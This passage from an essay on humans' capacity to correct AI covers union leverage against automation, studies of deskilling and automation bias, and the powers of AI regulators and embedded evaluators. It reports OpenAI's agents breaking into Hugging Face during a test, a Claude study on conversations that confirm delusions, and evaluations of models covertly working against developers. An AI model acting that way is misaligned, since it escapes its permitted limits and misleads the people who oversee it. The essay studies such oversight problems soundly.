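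The writers' contract expires on 1 May 2030, the actors' on 30 June and the dockworkers' on 30 September. Studios proposed the longer four-year term for actors, according to the *Summer 2026* (2026) issue of SAG-AFTRA's magazine. The extra year makes the industry more stable, but it also gives AI another year to improve before actors can threaten to strike again. In 2030, all three unions will have to bargain with employers who can automate whatever work the technology allows by then.

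### When an employer thinks it has a substitute

In March 2023, helpline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, voted to form a union. Days after the result became official, managers told them that the helpline would close and they would lose their jobs. The charity planned to direct people to a chatbot called Tessa instead. Managers attributed the closure to growing demand and legal liability, but the staff saw it as an attack on their union. At the end of May, the charity withdrew Tessa after a user reported that it gave weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

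The chatbot failed almost immediately, but the charity did not reopen the helpline. The union was tiny and never went on strike, and managers might have closed the service anyway. Still, the case shows that a substitute can end a union's leverage without working well, if the employer believes in it long enough to dismiss people.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has faced a less damaging form of substitution. In May 2025, the video game Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players in an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's consent. The union complained to the federal labour board that the company behind the game had, without notice or bargaining, replaced other actors who could play the part. Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood* stresses that the complaint is evidence of a dispute, not a ruling. The complaint doesn't show that the union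 lost any bargaining power.

An older dispute shows what happens when the substitute works. Britain's newspaper printers had been among the country's most powerful workers, because a newspaper that misses a day can never sell that day's copies. They were also well organised and had a long history of winning disputes. In January 1986, Rupert Murdoch moved his British newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in London, where journalists could type their articles straight into a computer and the company no longer needed its printers. More than 5,000 of them struck, and the company dismissed them. The newspapers continued to appear, and the unions gave up after about a year.

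### AI laboratory staff

The people who build AI may have more leverage over its development than any other workers. Few people can do their jobs, and rival companies would hire them within days. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. OpenAI reinstated him within five days. The staff overruled a board that was legally responsible for putting the company's mission ahead of profit, so AI workers do not always use their leverage in favour of caution.

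In July 2026, more than 1,100 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI laboratory staff about the speed of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. A concern that employees might have raised only in private thus became one that their employers publicly shared, which probably makes it safer for the next person to speak up.

The letter did not bind either company. OpenAI paused training later that summer, but it did so after its agents had attacked another company. The letter and the news of that attack came in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much the staff's views contributed. Employees who sign a letter also keep working. In 2023, OpenAI staff made a specific demand and said they would leave if the board refused it, whereas a company can endorse a general letter and change very little. Employees have done better with narrower demands, as when their objections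 led Greg Brockman to drop a $25 million political donation.

Even when workers win a concession, it may not last. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and Google did not renew it. The company also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Laboratory staff are unlikely to stay this scarce, because the companies are trying to automate their work. By Anthropic's own index, Claude, its AI model, led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from almost none in February. People still supervised that work, so the figure doesn't measure how much of it would continue if they walked out. Staff may become more valuable for a time as models write more of the code, because each remaining person directs more of it. But if the models eventually need little direction, the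 people best placed to slow AI down could be among the first to lose their bargaining power.

A walkout would also be hard to organise. Many employees own shares that lose value if their company falls behind, and those who care most about safety may be the most likely to quit, which would leave a more compliant staff. A walkout at one laboratory does little to slow the others unless their employees stop work too.

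### Whether leverage has already fallen

Three common measures of workers' power in the United States do not show that AI has reduced it.

- Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, fell from 20.1 percent in 1983 to 9.9 percent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nearly all of the decline came before generative AI.
- Large strikes have become more common since their low point. The bureau counted 5 stoppages of at least 1,000 workers in 2009, 33 in 2023 and 31 in 2024.
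- Labour's share of business income has fallen. In the third quarter of 2025 it was about 54 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. But it has been falling since around 2000, and economists also blame trade, market concentration and older kinds of automation.

The labour share supports the pessimists more than the other figures do, and it could keep falling because AI companies earn large profits with few employees. But it measures how income is divided, which depends on more than workers' bargaining power.

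Studies of employment disagree about whether AI has started to replace people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who study American payroll records, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Danish records.

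These results may be compatible, because workers under 26 in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force and could lose many jobs without changing the average much. The studies also cover different countries and periods, and the two that found little effect are at least a year older. If the gap for young workers is real and AI caused it, experienced union members would keep their jobs and leverage for a while, but fewer people would join unions, and unemployed graduates might be willing to replace strikers.

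A better measure of bargaining power would be how much output employers can maintain during a strike, but nobody publishes this figure regularly. The contracts of 2023 to 2026 show that some unions could still win terms on AI. However, well-organised unions in industries that still needed their members are the most likely to succeed, and 90 percent of American employees don't belong to any union.

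### From strikes to law

Workers who cannot win by striking can ask the state for protection. In September 2026, California banned employers from firing people on the decision of an AI system alone. The law protects workers who have no union or power to strike, and it applies equally to competing employers in the state. But it regulates how an employer chooses whom to fire, so a company may still replace a whole department with AI if a manager makes the decision. A manager who approves every AI recommendation may also satisfy the law without adding much judgement.

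Some countries give workers' representatives more lasting legal power. German works councils, which employees elect, can block some systems for monitoring staff until the employer reaches an agreement with them. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can also call in an outside expert, usually at the employer's expense. A council can use these rights even if its members are easy to replace.

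American unions already use the courts and legislatures as well as bargaining. In October 2026, the WGA and other entertainment unions filed a brief supporting the New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. A ruling that companies must get permission to train AI on copyrighted work could give writers something studios refused them in negotiations, though any payment for that permission might go to whoever owns the scripts.

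Workers who rely on legal protection depend on voters and the politicians they elect. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on automated firing. When SAG-AFTRA filed its complaint about Darth Vader, the labour board did not have enough members to decide cases because Trump had dismissed one. The industry's largest political network wants national AI rules, which could override state laws.

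Workers who have to rely on legislation are no longer a separate check on a government that ignores its voters. Unions raise money and supply volunteers for the politicians who pass labour laws, so a union that loses members to automation becomes less useful to those politicians when it needs their help more.

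## Whether people who rely on AI keep the skill to judge it

California's law on automated firing protects workers only if the manager who makes the final decision can tell when an AI recommendation is wrong. Similarly, a doctor's review of an AI diagnosis protects patients only if the doctor can recognize a mistake. If relying on AI weakens that ability, people may still have the authority to overrule the AI but not know when they should.

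Experienced people may lose a skill because they no longer practise it, and beginners may never acquire it because a machine does the tasks they would have learned from. The term "deskilling" covers both. People may also keep a skill but stop using it because they trust the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Experts who have lost a skill need practice and beginners need teaching, but a doctor who still has the skill and defers to a faulty system may only need a reason to examine the case herself.

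### Experts out of practice

The best-known study of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, some of which, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is commonly measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the system was switched on, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without AI while they were using it on other days.

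Before the system arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI. Allowing for chance, the drop could be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study. He and his colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it.

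AI may not be the only cause. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed about 74 percent more examinations in the second period than in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, lower than before the centres had any AI. A heavier workload or a change in patients could explain that, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, but they are rare, so the study could have missed a small decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss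 of skills* (2025).

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies found no loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients over three years, and detection without AI did not decline. But the doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide some loss.

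*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which they found a growth of at least five millimetres, a rougher measure than the Polish one.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
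|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss among either the inexperienced or the experienced doctors. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were somewhere between 24 percent lower and 12 percent higher after AI than before. In Poland the odds had fallen by about 31 percent, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

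### Whether a lost skill returns

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may be temporary, because they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial doesn't show anyone recovering a skill. The researchers didn't test the doctors without AI during the period when they were using it, so nobody knows whether they had lost any skill. The experienced doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI and may have paid little attention to it. Even if the skill does return when doctors stop using AI, that wouldn't help in a hospital that uses it all the time.

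Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks normally left to computers, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while supervising the automation seemed to keep more of these skills. This matters for correction because judging an AI system's work depends far more on thinking than on manual technique.

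None of these studies tests the bleakest prediction of Park and colleagues' model, which is that people who have lost almost all of a skill recover it extremely slowly. The doctors and pilots had lost at most part of theirs. People who never learned the skill have none to recover.

### Learners who never acquire the skill

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. Compared with students who had only books and notes, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse in an exam without AI. Those with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better during practice, but their exam scores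 were about the same as those of students who had practised without AI.

Programmers increasingly have to check code that AI has written, so the skill they risk losing is closer to correction. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Each engineer built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. Those who had AI help while coding averaged 50 percent, and the others averaged 67 percent, InfoQ (2026) reports. That difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect, though Engineer's Codex, a software blog, notes that each group had only 26 people. The gap was largest in debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. AI did not save a statistically significant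 amount of time. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. According to Anthropic's own account of the trial, engineers understood more if they asked the AI for explanations, or if they asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. But they chose to work that way, and people who want to understand things may learn more with any tool.

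Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI also makes people give up sooner. Their three experiments included 1,222 people in total. In one, adults solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. The comparison was partly unfair because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

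A second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before anyone used the chatbot. The gap in correct answers shrank, with chatbot users later solving 71 percent of the problems and people who had worked alone solving 77 percent. The difference in skipped problems was small enough to be chance. Most chatbot users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who had worked alone.

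These effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes. They would matter much more if they build up than if they wear off within hours, but Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know which happens. They also paid participants the same whether or not their answers were right. People who skipped fraction problems under those conditions might still persist when the outcome matters, such as when doing a tax return or treating a patient.

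### Experts who defer

Automation bias can lead people to accept an AI's mistakes even when they have the skill to catch them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

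A newer trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), reports that doctors who could consult correct chatbot advice scored 85 percent on six written cases. The other half, who could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, scored 73 percent. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the course clearly didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice.

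Both experiments compare good advice with bad advice, so neither shows how the doctors would have done without AI. A system that is usually right may save more patients than it harms, even if doctors accept most of its mistakes. But human checks are meant to catch mistakes, so for correction the mistakes matter more than the average outcome.

People may also pay less attention before a machine has given any advice. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. If the Polish doctors had formed a habit of looking less actively, they might have carried it into examinations without AI. They would then have seemed deskilled even though they could still find growths well when they concentrated.

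### Judgement in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* looks for something similar outside the laboratory. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two are Anthropic researchers. The four used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, and for ones in which people left moral judgements to the AI or let it make decisions that depended on their own values.

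Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Direct signs that users had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and direct signs that they had taken an action that was not really their own appeared in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who later regret following the AI's advice seldom come back to say so.

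Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which accounted for roughly 40 percent of all use. The figure for society and culture probably matters most for correction, since many political questions would fall in that category.

To see whether moderate or severe cases were becoming more common, the researchers had to use a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these cases rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It rose even among conversations on the same subjects. But the trend doesn't prove that Claude was doing more harm, because more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings, or people may have become more willing to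 confide in Claude.

Users rated these conversations higher than average. Ratings were lower where users had acted on the AI's advice and visibly regretted it, but users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. An AI company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of the worst cases, and one that trained its models on user ratings might make the problem worse.

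The study measures what happened in single conversations, which it distinguishes from a loss of ability. A person who lets Claude write a difficult message to her sister may still be able to write one herself. The study also notes that people can lose a skill without losing any control over their lives. For example, it treats someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation as no less empowered.

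### Which skills a society needs

One co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that deskilling is central to the danger. He has written that he doesn't fully understand or accept the concern and doesn't see why it must lead to total disempowerment. His doubt fits the paper's argument, which is about whether institutions need people, not how skilled they are.

Deskilling matters for whether people can reverse AI disempowerment, because they need competence as well as leverage. But most of the skills that AI might erode have little to do with reversing it. People who forget how to add fractions by hand can still notice that their officials have stopped listening to them. The skills that matter are those people would need to detect harm from an AI system, or to do its work if they switched it off.

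It takes far fewer skilled doctors to detect that AI-assisted doctors are missing more adenomas than to take over their work. Suppose a country performs a million colonoscopies a year and a doctor can do 500. If skilled doctors working unaided would find adenomas in 28 percent of patients and AI-assisted doctors find them in 22 percent, a researcher needs about 800 colonoscopies from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ten doctors who had kept their skill could do the 800 unaided ones in two months, but taking over all the work would require 2,000. A small group of experts can therefore detect the problem long after the profession has lost the ability to correct it.

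The small group has to be separate from everyone else. Doctors who rely on their own judgment make different mistakes, so a careless doctor's results stand out. If all the doctors defer to the same AI system, they will miss the same growths, and no one's results will look unusual. Only people who work without the system, or who have access to later cancer records, would see that something was wrong. They would also need the public to believe them, which is harder if voters ask an AI assistant whom to trust and it tells them what they want to hear.

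How much each problem matters depends on how fast disempowerment happens. If it takes five years, most of today's experts will still be working, and it will hardly matter that beginners are learning less. Automation bias would matter even then, since radiologists deferred to wrong advice within a single session. If it takes thirty years, nearly all of today's experts will have retired, and their successors will have trained with AI from the start.

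Even a little deskilling could do damage quickly in AI safety research. AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of this research, and a small number of people will judge the results. If those people came to accept plausible but mistaken work, the error could spread into every later system. No trial has yet tested whether such researchers lose their judgement as they delegate more.

### Keeping the skill in use

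Better-designed tools can prevent some of the harm. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues made some of the 199 participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, and made others wait or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who received the advice with an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. Together with the ratings in *Who's in Charge?*, this suggests that companies competing for satisfied users have little reason to offer such designs unless schools, employers or regulators ask for them.

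AI can also build skill. Gregory Kestin and colleagues, in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), taught two physics lessons to 194 Harvard students. Each student took one lesson in class and the other at home with an AI tutor that the teachers had carefully designed. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much students remembered later.

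Experienced people mainly need regular practice without AI, which experts quoted by The Decoder recommended for doctors after the Polish study. If the AI helps doctors find adenomas, a hospital that switches it off for practice will miss some it could have found. In the months after the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in about three more of every 100 patients with it than without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Practice on recorded examinations or in a simulator would avoid these misses but take up doctors' time.

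Airlines already pay for practice of this kind. American rules require their pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and instrument approaches, so no airline can undercut its rivals by skipping the training. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam satellite signals. It could bring the training back because some people still knew how to navigate that way. A hospital or an insurer has no such enemy to worry about, and it may not pay for skills it hopes never to use unless a regulator requires it to.

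## Whether regulators can keep up

A regulator could require hospitals to make sure some doctors stay practised at working without AI, much as American rules keep airline pilots flying by hand. A regulator needs legal powers, staff, money and access to information about AI systems to regulate them, and it must act quickly enough to keep up as they change. In 2025 and 2026 regulators gained powers overall, and outsiders learned more about what happens inside the leading AI companies. Public agencies still had very little money compared with those companies, and the most ambitious law took years to come into force.

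### New powers in Europe

The largest gain came on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

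So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

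The office may also have less power over the 2026 incidents than it appears to. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. A Commission official argues that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says this reading could lead to the first court battles. If the companies won, the office could do little about a model that caused trouble in the months when only its developer was using it.

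Europe also postponed some powers. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a public benefit, require human oversight. They were due to apply in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus moved most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

### American states and the attempt to override them

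In the United States, states passed new laws while the federal government tried to limit them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Two California bills deal with who may do such checks. SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 covers the registration of auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. The count comes from an industry association that wants a single national standard, so the association has a reason to emphasise the number of state laws.

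In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump, acting without Congress, ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws.

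The election changed the direction of the main bill in Congress. A June 2026 draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and the president could still veto the bill.

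By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any state's AI law, but federal pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's. In 2024 the state passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for strict rules, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits may not have been the deciding factor, since Colorado's governor already had doubts about the original law when he signed it.

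### Staff and money

Public bodies that test AI have grown since 2023, but they remain very small compared with the companies they test. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 with a handful of researchers, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year. It cannot compel companies to do anything. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them promote the use of AI or fund research rather than enforce the law. The office can also get advice from a new panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

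The United States spends much less. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for what was then the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the company spends the British institute's annual budget in about two and a half days, and the American centre's $10 million in under seven hours. Most of OpenAI's money goes on building models, which a regulator can inspect without building its own, so spending on safety is a fairer comparison. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a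 plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year for each company, more than twice the British institute's annual budget.

Pay may be a bigger problem than budgets, because only a few thousand people have the skills that regulators and AI companies both want. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, which is high for a civil servant. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times as much, on top of salary. Some researchers accept the lower pay to work in the public interest. A regulator that relies on such people can hire a good small team but would struggle to expand quickly after an incident.

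### What regulators and outside evaluators may see

Regulators learn about AI incidents mainly from the companies involved. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the Commission receives incident reports but has no overall picture, and that it learned of some cases from the press. She attributed this to companies sometimes not knowing what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Regulators who rely on company reports can therefore miss incidents even when the companies are honest.

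*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, and it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose cooperation it will probably need. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could reveal information a company would prefer to leave out.

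Outside evaluators have gained more access than regulators have. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. After the breach, METR and Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with roughly an employee's access.

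Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, reports that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's plans with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

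| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
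| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

These terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they talk in depth. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI keeps the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI voluntarily chose credible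 partners but agrees that it did not keep Altman's promise.

A separate dispute concerned what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over this. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. Under the terms Apollo later agreed to, OpenAI may remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

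With that right, readers can at least know what is missing. But all of this access depends on contracts and public promises. If OpenAI decided not to renew Apollo's four months of access, no law would require it to give anyone else access.

### Five years for a law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and could first enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, five years and three months later. METR measures an AI system's capability by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, it would have doubled almost ten times while the Act went from proposal to enforcement, a roughly 900-fold increase.

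The speeds of AI progress and regulation are hard to compare. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a 900-fold longer time horizon does not make a system 900 times harder to regulate. Some rules, such as a duty to report break-ins, also need no rewriting when models improve. Technical thresholds may need updating, such as the FRONTIER Act's, which covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Better methods could produce dangerous models with fewer operations.

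Counting from the 2021 proposal also exaggerates the delay, because that proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, largely because of ChatGPT, which came out three years and eight months before the start date of the enforcement powers. Part of that time was a deliberate grace period for companies to prepare.

Legislators can also move much faster. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, in July 2026. The same package that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into Grok, xAI's chatbot, over such images on the social network X. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide revenue, according to The Brussels Times'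 *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That was less than eleven months after the investigation opened, which makes the ban one of the best examples the optimists have. The harm had obvious victims, though, and the ban would cost few companies much money.

Regulators can still be slow once they have their powers. The AI Office sent its first requests within about a month. But it did not ask OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents until 6 November, fifteen weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. At that point, the Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests.

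In the simple model of correction, if people become concerned promptly but eventually lose all capacity to correct, a five-year process leaves them a little over two years to act. A law that took as long as the AI Act would come too late unless work on it had begun well beforehand. A twenty-year process would leave time to pass such a law and enforce it for a few years.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Capture can happen without bribery. Officials may hope for a job in the industry, or come to see problems as the industry does because nearly everything they know comes from it.

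In 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the draft AI Act, and that some changes it wanted appeared in the final text. This is documented influence, but not necessarily regulatory capture, since OpenAI may have persuaded the officials with good arguments.

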